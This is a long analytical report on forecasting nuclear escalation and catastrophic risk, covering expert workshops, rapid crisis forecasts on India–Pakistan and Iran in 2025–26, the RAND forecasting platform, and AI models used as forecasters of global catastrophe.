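| 1 | Another 100 people have died |
| 2 | The adversary has alerted its nuclear forces, making them ready to launch |
| 3 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States has used a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Threshold 3 covers any detonation outside the adversary's own territory, even a test over the open sea. The researchers chose this broad rule to avoid arguments about motive. For example, a government could call a high-altitude explosion a test even if the electromagnetic pulse damaged enemy ships nearby. A strike on Guam, a US territory, apparently belongs under threshold 3, while one on Hawaii belongs under threshold 5.

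In each scenario, p(m,n) is the probability that a crisis at threshold m goes directly to threshold n. Participants had to estimate the probabilities of the five single steps, from p(0,1) to p(4,5). They could also estimate any of ten "branch" probabilities for crises that skip one or more thresholds. For example, p(0,2) is the chance of a nuclear alert before another 100 people die, and p(2,4) is the chance that the United States responds to an alert by using nuclear weapons first. The steps and branches form 16 pathways from threshold 0 to threshold 5.

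The escalation ladder comes from the strategist Herman Kahn, whose version had 44 rungs. Kahn meant it as a heuristic and did not claim that every crisis follows the rungs in order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test of how AI language models choose in nuclear crises, reduces the ladder to five options and leaves open whether conventional force is less escalatory than a nuclear threat. The workshops had the same problem ordering deaths and alerts, and the branches partly solve it by letting either come first.

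However, a crisis in the model can only stop or move up. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that escalation can be more like an escalator, a vortex or a roller coaster than a ladder. The model doesn't easily fit a crisis in which governments stand their forces down and put them back on alert a week later.

### A worked example

Suppose a participant gives these answers for one scenario and leaves every other branch at zero:

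p(0,1) = 0.4, p(0,2) = 0.1, p(1,2) = 0.3, p(2,3) = 0.1, p(3,4) = 0.3, p(4,5) = 0.5

The adversary can alert its nuclear forces either straight away or after 100 more deaths, so

P(alert) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22

P(nuclear use) = 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.022

P(strikes on a US state) = 0.022 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0033

This participant therefore sees a 2.2% chance of nuclear use and a 0.33% chance of nuclear strikes on a US state. The next table shows where the crisis could end.

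| Last threshold reached | Probability |
|---|---|
| Starting crisis | 50% |
| 100 more deaths | 28% |
| Nuclear alert | 19.8% |
| Adversary's regional nuclear use | 1.54% |
| US nuclear use | 0.33% |
| Strikes on a US state | 0.33% |

To compare the steps, the researchers calculated a "return on risk reduction investment", the percentage fall in the probability of strikes on a US state when one p(m,n) falls by 1%. Lowering p(4,5) from 0.5 to 0.495 cuts the 0.33% probability of such strikes by 1%. The return is the same for p(3,4) and p(2,3), because every pathway to threshold 5 in this example includes them. Lowering p(0,2) by 1%, from 0.1 to 0.099, reduces the chance of an alert from 0.22 to 0.219, which cuts the chance of strikes on a US state by only 0.45%.

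The return on a step is the share of the final risk that passes through it. In the example, 45% of the risk to US states comes from crises with an early alert. Returns don't depend on the overall level of risk. If the participant thought each of the last three steps was 100 times less likely, the final risk would fall by a factor of a million, but every return would stay the same. People who disagree greatly about the level of danger can therefore still agree on where to intervene.

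The name is slightly misleading, because the calculation leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve. Persuading a president not to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons could be far harder than preventing an early alert.

### Disagreements of up to twenty orders of magnitude

In one China scenario, the participants' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state ranged over twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's figures gave a probability of about 9%, and another's gave about one in 10²¹. The researchers illustrated the gap by imagining that the scenario started afresh every second. The first attack would then come after 11 seconds on average by the first participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by the second's. By comparison, the 2022 forecasts of the risk to London ranged over six or seven orders of magnitude.

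Participants' estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest 15%. As a result, the researchers couldn't tell whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with China or Russia, or whether a leader's death was more dangerous than an external dispute.

Participants' forecasts also implied more confidence about how a war would escalate than they expressed in discussion. Most stressed that escalation was hard to foresee, but on average each participant assigned 70 to 75% of their estimated risk of strikes on a US state to one of the 16 pathways. If all the pathways were equally likely, each would have about 6%.

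Participants disagreed about which pathway was most likely, with between five and eight different favourites for each scenario. In one North Korea scenario, by one participant's figures, 99.999% of the risk came from a direct jump from the starting crisis to strikes on a US state, while by another's, all of it came from climbing every step of the escalation ladder in order.

### How much of the spread comes from the method

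The researchers conclude that the uncertainty comes from disagreement among informed people about how escalation works and "is not a methodological artifact of forecasting." They also list weaknesses in their own design, some of which could have greatly widened the spread.

Much of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, which also widened the range of the London estimates. The two extreme answers in the China scenario are equivalent to about 62% and 0.006% at each of five steps. These differ by four orders of magnitude per step, which is still large but less puzzling than the twenty orders of magnitude between the overall estimates.

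How much multiplication widens disagreement depends on whether the same people give lower estimates at every step. Suppose people typically differ by a factor of three on each of the five steps. If their differences are unrelated from step to step, their final answers will typically differ by a factor of about 12. If the same people are always lower, the factor is 243.

The optional branches can have an even larger effect. Someone who gives 1% to each of the five steps and leaves the branches blank gets a total of one in 10 billion, with 100% of the risk on the full ladder. If that person also enters a one-in-100,000 chance of jumping straight to strikes on a US state, the total rises by a factor of 100,000, to about one in 100,000, and 99.999% of the risk is on the direct pathway. The two North Korea participants had these same shares, so their apparent certainty may have come largely from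 which boxes they filled in.

The researchers accept that optional branches may have biased people towards step-by-step escalation, but they worried that requiring 15 probabilities per scenario would make an already difficult exercise unmanageable.

Some participants did not know what a conditional probability was when they arrived, and a few still struggled after practising. If the participant in the worked example had misunderstood and given the chance of reaching each threshold from the start of the crisis, instead of from the previous threshold, the five answers would have been 0.4, 0.22, 0.022, 0.0066 and 0.0033. Multiplying them would have given about one in 24 million, when the participant believed the chance was about one in 300.

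But confusion is unlikely to be the main explanation. The London forecasters had excellent records and presumably understood conditional probabilities, yet they disagreed by at least six orders of magnitude over only four steps.

The lack of a fixed time frame probably matters less. Participants estimated what would happen over the whole crisis, however long it lasted. Nuclear specialists expected events to move quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly change their answers. Forecasters mostly expected a slower crisis and would have given lower probabilities with a one-year limit. This could explain a modest gap between the two groups, but not a gap of many orders of magnitude.

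Each workshop used a different pair of states. This cannot explain the spread of answers within a single scenario, because everyone in the room had read the same text, but it does make the workshops hard to compare. At the China workshop, for example, participants cared more about how the next 100 people died, while at the other two they cared more about who the dead were. Nobody can tell whether the subject or the participants caused this difference. The researchers regret the choice and would now run the same four scenarios, about one pair of states, at all three workshops.

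Participants also saw the researchers' analysis only after they had submitted their answers. Someone who wrote down five small numbers may never have believed the risk was one in 10²¹, and might have raised some of them after seeing the result. In October 2022, Samotsvety's forecasters put the risk of a strike on London three times higher when they estimated it directly than when they multiplied the probabilities of the steps.

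Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, used almost the opposite design. They gave twenty specialists and forecasters some training, asked them for the overall chance of a US–China nuclear exchange before 2030, and only then broke the risk into parts. The geometric mean of the overall estimates was 1.3%. In the model built from the later answers, the risk is 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and 1.1% if it does not.

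These figures look much more settled than the ones from the workshops, but they are averages, and an average can hide any amount of disagreement. The structure of the model matters too, because a regional war can affect the risk of a nuclear exchange only by making American deployments more likely. If China takes control of Taiwan, the chance of deployments rises to 38%, so the risk of a nuclear exchange is

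0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% ≈ 2.0%

which is the published figure. The model therefore gives a Chinese conquest of Taiwan without American nuclear deployments the same 1.1% risk as no war and no deployments. It is hard to believe that the participants would have said so if asked directly. The method can make forecasts look too tidy as well as too scattered.

Data on past wars support the view that escalation is very unpredictable. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, measured how annual battle deaths changed during conflicts between 1946 and 2008. A war was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier the next year as it was to become less deadly by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence on wars between states is thin,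 since only 18 lasted long enough to measure a change, and none was nuclear.

However, people can agree on the probabilities of an unpredictable process, as they do with roulette. Experts on escalation don't have the hundreds of past cases that would bring their estimates together. The researchers are probably right that the participants disagreed deeply, but the figure of twenty orders of magnitude exaggerates the disagreement. To measure the exaggeration, they could give all the participants the same scenario and ask half to estimate the final risk directly and the other half to estimate the probability of each step.

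### After the first nuclear weapon

The researchers called a set of answers optimistic if the participant rated a nuclear war as most likely to stop after the adversary's regional use, less likely to stop after US use, and least likely to reach a US state. Counting each participant's answers for each scenario as a separate set, about two thirds were optimistic. Another 19% implied that the adversary was more willing than the United States to run nuclear risks, and 10% implied the reverse.

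The label "optimistic" is generous because it requires only that the three endings be in that order, however close their probabilities are. Strikes on a US state could still have a probability of almost one in three. The broad definition of nuclear use also makes it easier to be optimistic. Participants at all three workshops generally thought that the adversary's first use would most probably be a test or demonstration, and that Washington was unlikely to respond with a nuclear weapon. A war that ended after one nuclear explosion over an empty sea would therefore count as successful control of nuclear escalation.

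Participants disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter after nuclear weapons had been used. One person at the North Korea workshop expected the four crises to develop differently until the first nuclear use and identically afterwards. Another expected three of the four to develop almost identically before first use and differently afterwards. Across the workshops, 18 of the 39 sets of answers showed the same view of nuclear escalation in all four scenarios, 19 showed two views and two showed three. Governments could prepare one plan for stopping any nuclear war if the original dispute becomes irrelevant, but they would need to know what each side was fighting for if it still matters.

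The researchers found no relationship between participants' field of expertise and their estimates of escalation. This does not contradict the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey, because a difference that large would have been almost impossible to detect with so few participants and such scattered estimates.

### Nuclear alerts as a warning sign

The participants agreed more closely about nuclear alerts. Their figures implied that if an adversary alerts its nuclear forces, there is a 40 to 45% chance that fewer than 100 more people will have died by then. In the worked example, the chance is 0.1 / 0.22, or 45%. This estimate depends on p(0,2), an optional branch, so participants who left it blank may have unintentionally lowered the average.

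In the worked example, an alert is also a much stronger warning than the number of deaths. The chance of nuclear use starts at 2.2%. It rises to 3% if 100 more people die without an alert, and to 10% if the adversary alerts its forces. Analysts who judged the danger mainly by casualties would therefore badly underestimate it in any crisis with an early alert.

The danger of an alert depends partly on the reason for it. Participants thought that a government might alert its forces because it feared losing them to an attack, or because it wanted to frighten an opponent, divide the United States from its allies, impress its own public or practise. Leaders who fear losing their weapons have a reason to fire them soon that leaders who want to look strong at home do not have. The single number p(2,3) covers both cases. Putin's announcement of an alert in February 2022 did not lead to nuclear use.

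The researchers recommend more work on preventing early alerts, partly because there have been several real ones to study. The benefit would probably be a little smaller than the calculated return, since a crisis without an early alert can still get worse. In the worked example, preventing every early alert would reduce the risk to US states by 45% if the rest of the crisis stayed the same. If the crises that would have had an early alert instead developed like the others, some would reach an alert later, and the risk would fall by 39%.

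Hu and colleagues propose measures that could help at this stage. China and the United States could warn each other before moving bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and could promise not to bring short-range nuclear weapons into a regional war. They could also suspend bomber flights or port visits by missile submarines that the other side might mistake for preparations to attack. These measures would restrain both American and Chinese forces. The workshops' ladder has no threshold for an American alert, although such an alert could be one reason an adversary fears for its own forces.

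### Why the proposals missed the most important steps

On average, the steps with the highest returns were p(4,5), p(3,4) and p(2,3). At the end of the North Korea workshop, the researchers asked each participant to suggest one way to reduce the risk, but few suggestions addressed those steps. At the next two workshops, they told each participant which step had the highest return according to that person's own numbers, and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled, especially with the higher steps. They would probably have made most of their proposals without the exercise, such as hotlines, better missile defences, or a US declaration that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

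One reason is that nuclear policy since the Cold War has concentrated on preventing first use, so specialists have few ready-made ideas for what to do afterwards. Donors have done little to change this. Founders Pledge, which advises people on charitable giving, describes work on controlling escalation after the first nuclear explosion as severely neglected.

Intervening at the top of the escalation ladder is also hard. The probability p(4,5) mostly reflects the chance that Kim, Putin or Xi would attack the United States itself after an American nuclear strike. By then a few people would be making decisions very quickly, and a hotline might be damaged or its messages disbelieved. Participants also recognised that measures to deter an adversary often conflict with measures to reassure it. For example, a threat that makes a deliberate attack less likely can also make a panicked one more likely.

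A probability also leaves out the participant's reasons. Two participants could both put p(3,4) at 0.3, one thinking the president might retaliate because allies demanded it and the other because US forces were losing. Those two causes would need different remedies. The researchers suggest dividing each step into several causes with their own probabilities, but there was no time for that in a one-day workshop.

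The mismatch also depends on the outcome the researchers chose. They calculated returns for strikes on a US state, but a government might care more about preventing any nuclear use. The table compares the two outcomes for the worked example.

| Step cut by 1% | Fall in risk of strikes on a US state | Fall in risk of any nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| p(0,1) | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| p(0,2) | 0.45% | 0.45% |
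| p(1,2) | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| p(2,3) | 1% | 1% |
| p(3,4) | 1% | 0% |
| p(4,5) | 1% | 0% |

Working on the last two steps does not help prevent first use, and the participants' usual proposals seem better suited to that goal. Acton suspected in 2023 that most decision-makers doubt they could control a nuclear war and therefore try to avoid first use. The participants may have been answering as those officials would. Working on the last two steps may still be worthwhile because an attack on American cities, and the likely retaliation, could kill far more people than a single regional strike.

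At least one policy from the 2024 survey, ending the president's sole authority to launch, applies directly to p(3,4). Workshop participants pointed out that the US response would depend heavily on who was president, and requiring other officials to approve a launch would reduce that dependence.

The researchers also want intelligence agencies to tell leaders during a crisis how uncertain any estimate of the chance of nuclear use is, perhaps by including the range of individual estimates behind it. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in early 2025 that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use would be extremely serious, and that such worries were part of why the US was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons. A leader would probably read a 15% estimate differently if the individual estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

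They also recommend asking advisers, one at a time if possible, how they think the crisis would become nuclear. If two advisers both put the risk at 5%, one might be worried about a desperate attack after a battlefield defeat and the other about a launch after a false alarm. Military restraint could help with the first risk, while the second would call for better communication and more time to check the warning.

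## Forecasts made within hours during the crises of 2025 and 2026

The Carnegie workshops gave participants a day to think about imagined crises, but officials in a real crisis may have to choose a response overnight. The Swift Centre, a non-profit with a panel of professional forecasters, tries to work at that speed. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports on a July 2025 discussion in which the Swift Centre's director, James Newport, described forecasts delivered within 12 hours on that year's conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. Newport recommended breaking a danger such as nuclear war into precursor events, so that officials know what to watch for.

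### India and Pakistan, May 2025

After the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, the Swift Centre asked its panel whether fighting between Indian and Pakistani forces would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties before 15 May. The average forecast was 8.5%, and individual forecasts ranged from 2% to 28%. The forecasters then answered four more questions twice, once assuming that the fighting reached this level and once assuming that it did not. The news and opinion site UnHerd (2025) published the results on 5 May. Its article describes the panel as including Good Judgment Project superforecasters and financial professionals, but does not give the panel's size.

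| Outcome | With 100 or more casualties by 15 May | With fewer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 uniformed deaths by 30 June | 19% | 2.3% |
| Indus Waters Treaty fully reinstated by the end of 2025 | 22% | 67% |
| Indian pharmaceutical exports in 2025 | $29 billion | $31 billion |
| India or Pakistan uses a nuclear weapon | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The averages imply an overall chance of nuclear use of

0.085 × 3.3% + 0.915 × 0.1% ≈ 0.37%

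About three quarters of this risk comes from scenarios with 100 or more casualties. The published nuclear question has no deadline, so it is unclear what period the 0.37% covers.

The forecasters disagreed about the base rate for the first question. Fighting had killed at least 100 people in only two of the previous 35 years, which gives about 0.2% for a two-week period. One forecaster instead counted six smaller conflicts since 1971, one of which had clearly passed the threshold, which gives about one in six. This second base rate is about 75 times as high and suits a crisis that has already begun, but it depends on the one conflict that passed the threshold.

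The panel thought neither government wanted to use nuclear weapons. The forecasters worried more about misread intentions, Pakistan's unclear threshold for using tactical weapons, and a local commander firing one without orders. The last danger seemed smaller because Pakistan appears to store its warheads apart from their launchers.

India attacked Pakistan on the night of 6 May. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that about 70 people, including civilians, died in four days of fighting, which ended with a ceasefire on 10 May. The two countries had fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons.

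The accuracy of the 8.5% forecast depends on how "casualties" is defined. UnHerd's article mostly uses the word to mean deaths, and by that count the fighting stayed below the threshold. Military usage also includes the wounded, and counting them could have taken the total past 100. The forecast's simple Brier score is 0.007 if the threshold was not reached and 0.84 if it was.

The same ambiguity makes it unclear which treaty forecast to score. After the Pahalgam attack, India had suspended the treaty, which governs how the two countries share the Indus river system. It was still suspended at the end of the year, so the 67% forecast would score 0.45 and the 22% forecast 0.05.

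The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) soon wrote a clearer version covering fighting between June and September. Its question *Will hostilities between Pakistan and India result in at least 100 total...* counted injuries and deaths together and required at least one death. Government announcements alone were not sufficient evidence. This precaution was sensible because the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that unprecedented levels of disinformation had obscured what happened in the fighting.

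### Israel, Iran and the United States, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and military leaders on 13 June 2025. The Swift Centre does not appear to have published its forecasts on this war, or scores for any of its crisis forecasts. Sentinel, a forecasting team that reviews global risks weekly, published what it called "rapid-fire" forecasts within days of the attack in *Israel attacks Iran, US protests continue, China deploys 2 aircraft carriers* (2025). It updated them a week later, after US forces had struck three Iranian nuclear sites, in its next review, *US bombs Iran, India again rejects water treaty* (2025). The table combines the figures from both reviews.

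| Event | First forecast | After the US strikes | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes Iranian soil by end of August | 43% | – | Yes |
| Iran attacks a US base by end of August | 38% | 67% | Yes |
| Iran blocks the Strait of Hormuz or attacks a tanker there by end of August | 32% | 28% | No |
| Iran attacks a Gulf state's oil facility by end of August | 12% | 11% | No |
| Ayatollah Khamenei is killed or flees by end of 2025 | 58% | 65% | No |
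| The Islamic Republic falls by end of 2025 | 51% | 59% | No |
| Nuclear detonation in the Middle East within 12 months | 0.4% | 0.07% | No |

The first forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would earn. Seven answers about one war are too few to judge the team, but its forecasts of regime change were clearly too high.

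Individual forecasts of the regime's fall ranged from 20% to 78%. In a discussion that Sentinel published, Nuño Sempere, who had helped defend Samotsvety's London estimate, started from a base rate of 2 to 4% a year, based on how often governments in neighbouring countries had fallen. Sempere raised this to 25% because of recent events, but thought 50% was too high. A forecast of 25% would have scored 0.06, compared with 0.26 for the team's 51%.

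Sentinel also worded some of its questions imprecisely because it was working quickly. One reader asked whether a nuclear test would count as a detonation, and another asked whether an attack on a base had to succeed.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing many of its senior leaders, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Three Perspectives on What Is Happening in Iran*. Early in the year, forecasters on Good Judgment Open had put the chance of a US strike before 26 December at 75%. Newport (2026) writes that the Swift Centre had also thought war more likely than betting markets did, but gives no probability that could be scored.

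On 24 March, Newport published three new forecasts, none of them about nuclear use. The panel gave a 30% chance that the United States would deploy more than 1,000 troops into Iran before 31 May, and a 35% chance of a recession in the United States or the European Union in 2026. Its median forecast was that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would return to normal, defined as a seven-day average of 60 ship arrivals a day, three weeks after the United States withdrew or stopped fighting indefinitely. The panel was 90% confident that this would happen within eight weeks.

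Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was still at a standstill in mid-June, despite a ceasefire. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* then gave a 68% chance of normal traffic on at least one day before September. The United States and Iran later signed an agreement that ran from 17 June to 14 July. Traffic in those four weeks peaked at an average of about 27 ships a day, according to Universal Asset Owners' investor newsletter *A signed deal reopened Hormuz to 27 ships a day*. In mid-November, Global Trade Alert (2026) reported that Washington had not answered an Iranian offer to reopen the strait.

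The Swift panel was far too optimistic if the June agreement counts as an indefinite end to the fighting, but if it does not count because it was temporary, the three-week period may never have begun. The question did not cover a truce that lapsed after four weeks. One forecaster had foreseen part of the problem, expecting Iran's Revolutionary Guards to keep control of the strait after the war and charge ships to pass.

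### What makes a useful indicator

During a crisis, a short-term question is useful if outsiders can observe the answer in time to act and if that answer would change their estimate of the risk of escalation. The Carnegie participants agreed most closely on nuclear alerts as a warning sign, but outsiders might not be able to observe an alert if a government kept it secret.

The Swift Centre's casualty question does best on the third test. It scores about 20% of the maximum for a forecast of nuclear use by the measure in FRI's conditional trees study, where the best question scored 6.34% with superforecasters. Its deadline was also only ten days after publication. But its central term was ambiguous, and deaths were a poor measure of this crisis. India and Pakistan crossed a new threshold with their missile strikes while killing fewer than 100 people. An official who relied on the casualty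 count could have concluded that the nuclear risk was only 0.1%.

Good Judgment Open's *When will the national military forces, militia, and/or law enforcement personnel* (2025) was about when India would strike Pakistan outside disputed Kashmir. It opened two days after the Pahalgam attack, and the answer was known 12 days later. The crowd's last forecast gave 57% to the correct period, the first half of May. A companion question on Good Judgment Open gave a 34% chance that Pakistan would strike India outside Kashmir before 14 May, and it did. These strikes were easier to observe than casualties and more closely reflected how the conflict was widening. Neither question was paired with a forecast of nuclear use if the strike happened, so officials could not tell from these forecasts how much more dangerous a strike would make the crisis.

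Sentinel's question about an Iranian attack on a US base also resolved quickly, but the result was easy to misread. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar on 23 June after giving warning through the Qatari government. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) that Iran wanted to restore deterrence without further escalation. A ceasefire followed almost immediately. In its own update, Sentinel also estimated the chance that an attack attributed to Iran would kill an American. This is probably a better indicator, because Washington would have found a deadly attack harder to ignore.

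The same indicator can also lead forecasters to raise the probability of one outcome and lower that of another. After the American strikes, Sentinel's forecasters thought an attack on a US base was more likely and a nuclear detonation in the region less likely. Most of them believed the damage to Iran's nuclear programme had reduced the risk of a detonation.

### The RAND Forecasting Initiative

The Swift Centre and Sentinel wrote their questions after each crisis began. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) instead kept a large group of forecasters at work all year, until RAND closed it in 2026. RFI began as Foretell, the Georgetown University platform on which Samotsvety made its name. The University of Maryland later ran it as INFER, and RAND took over in 2024. RFI's archive records 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people on 409 questions over seven seasons.

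Staff began with a request from RAND researchers or the policymakers they supported. They broke the strategic issue into "drivers", the forces that would shape it, and then into "signals", the events or measurements that would show which way each driver was moving. Staff then turned these signals into forecasting questions. One set of questions on Iran, for example, had 11 tagged to its nuclear programme and seven to violent groups it influences.

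Afterwards, staff combined the forecasts into a report, dashboard or index. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, this step depended on managers' and specialists' understanding of how the forecasts interacted. The Swift Centre's conditional forecasts express such interactions as numbers, which makes them easier to challenge.

Anyone could apply to forecast, and RAND's own analysts joined in September 2024. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the consensus on a question began as the mean of all forecasts, with plans to give more weight over time to people with better records. The platform ranked forecasters by comparing their Brier scores with the crowd's. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that a group of 50 paid "Pros" outperformed the crowd throughout 2024.

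The platform's last season included these questions on conflict, shown with the crowd's forecasts from December 2025 to February 2026. The sources are the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, an earlier list with the same title, and the platform's page of live questions.

| Event | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| China invades, blockades or attacks Taiwan's main island within six months | 1% |
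| China holds military exercises within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan, February–July 2026 | 78% |
| North Korea tests a missile, February–March 2026 | 93% |
| Russia invades Moldova before April 2027 | 5% |
| Russia invades Georgia before April 2027 | 3% |
| Russia invades Estonia before April 2027 | 3% |

The exercises are a weak warning sign because forecasters already expected them. They put the chance at 78%, so learning that the exercises have happened can multiply the estimated risk of an attack by at most 1/0.78, a 28% increase. Exercises of an unusual size, or a closure of the waters around the island, could be more informative.

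RAND scored 298 of the 409 questions, and its archive shows the outcome and the crowd's forecasts for each. RAND does not appear to have published an overall score or calibration figures for the conflict questions. The Russian invasion questions run past the platform's closure, so their forecasters will not get scores there.

The archive's summary figures can also make the crowd look better than it was. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) opened on 18 June, and the crowd's final forecast was 92%. American bombers struck on 21 June, but RAND did not resolve the question until two days later, so the 92% may include forecasts made after the attack. Good Judgment Open's *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2025) closed on the evening of the attack, which left far less time for such forecasts.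 Judging whether a crowd gave useful warning requires its forecast at a fixed time before the event.

The crowd forecast on an older question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Iran be at war with another country in the next year?* (2024), gave little warning. It was 29% on the day in June 2025 when Iran's supreme leader spoke of war with Israel. The question required a declaration of war or a statement that Iran was at war, not just fighting, so forecasters had to predict what leaders would say as well as what their forces would do.

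### Whether officials use the forecasts

*About INFER* listed the US intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and State among the organisations INFER supported. RAND's 2024 review describes work on Russian disinformation in Germany, Chinese chipmaking equipment and, for an unnamed government client, hostile action in the South China Sea. It does not identify any decision that a forecast changed. Secrecy could explain this omission, but outsiders still have little evidence that the forecasts affected policy.

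Speakers at the 2025 webinar acknowledged that people in nuclear policy often resist forecasting, but said that officials already make predictions and forecasting makes them explicit. Karim Kamel of Open Nuclear Network argued that an analyst who replaces "high likelihood" with "60% in the next six months" has to defend every hidden assumption. This is a good reason for analysts to use numbers, but it does not show that their superiors will act on them. A forecast that puts the risk of nuclear use at 3.3% instead of 0.1% is most useful to an official who has already decided how high the risk must be before they evacuate an embassy or call the other government.

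A quick panel may also know less than an intelligence agency. In June 2025, Sentinel's forecasters knew from public reports that at least 32 American refuelling aircraft had flown to Europe and that Washington had ordered some of its personnel out of the region. They had no access to military orders or the president's private conversations. They put the probability of a US strike at 43%, which was a reasonable reading of the public evidence, but an agency with access to the plans might have done much better.

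Forecasters generally answer that the two kinds of analysis should work together. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting to the agencies' existing methods without replacing them. ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory that ran INFER, points out in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting* that hired experts can also have biases and poorly aligned incentives.

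An outside panel can therefore serve as a check on an agency's forecasts. If the agency puts the chance of a strike at 80% and the panel puts it at 40%, an official can ask what secret evidence accounts for the difference. The official should probably trust the agency's figure if it has intercepted orders, but the panel's forecast deserves more weight if the agency has mostly read the same news reports as the panel.

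Agencies would need a reason to invite such a comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* warns that a forecasting programme must account for incentives within and between agencies. It urges the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to resume its work on crowd forecasting, and suggests two organisations that could develop a pilot programme: RFI and one run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. RFI has closed, so the government would have to use the MITRE-run organisation or find a new one.

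## AI models as forecasters of catastrophe, 2026

In 2026, the year RAND closed its forecasting crowd, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses no human forecasters. AIRO publishes probabilities of global catastrophe from four AI models and updates them every week. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch in September, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, from Anthropic. The combined forecast is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts.

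According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The median participant in FRI's 2024 nuclear survey took nine hours to complete it. Fatigue doesn't limit a model, so it can answer the same question for many dates and death tolls and repeat the forecasts the following week.

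AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. It also covers smaller harms from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. In these smaller categories, $220 billion in economic damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

### The models and the human panel

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included similar questions. The table compares the experts' medians with AIRO's figures from 10 September.

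| Event | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any global catastrophe within 12 months | 0.04% | – |
| Any global catastrophe by 2030 | 1.1% | – |
| Any global catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any global catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
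| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The definitions differ slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that LEAP counts a catastrophe if, within five years, over a tenth of those living at the outset have died. Read literally, that includes ordinary deaths, which amount to nearly 4% of the world's population over five years. Counting them would make LEAP's threshold easier to reach, so this difference can't explain why the experts' figures are lower.

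The models and the experts disagree mostly about AI. Subtracting the median forecast for AI-caused catastrophes from the median for all catastrophes leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts for 2050. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the two panels evidently gave similar forecasts for everything else that could kill a tenth of humanity.

The models and the experts may also have assumed different rates of AI progress. LEAP asked for forecasts under particular scenarios. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. AIRO's 6% and 12.3% are close to the rapid-progress forecasts. The models and the experts might therefore disagree more about how soon advanced AI will arrive than about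 how dangerous it is.

AIRO's own median hides some disagreement. For 2050, the four forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models were therefore well above the human experts, and one was slightly below them. If a new model that also gave 1.5% replaced one of the three, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%. The dashboard figure can therefore change because the ensemble changed, even if the actual risk did not.

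### Where nuclear war fits

Neither FRI's announcement nor its project page lists a separate forecast for nuclear war. The forecasts of any global catastrophe combine that risk with pandemics and all other causes. As a rough guide, the median superforecaster in FRI's 2022 tournament gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That would account for most of the 2.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk not attributed to AI.

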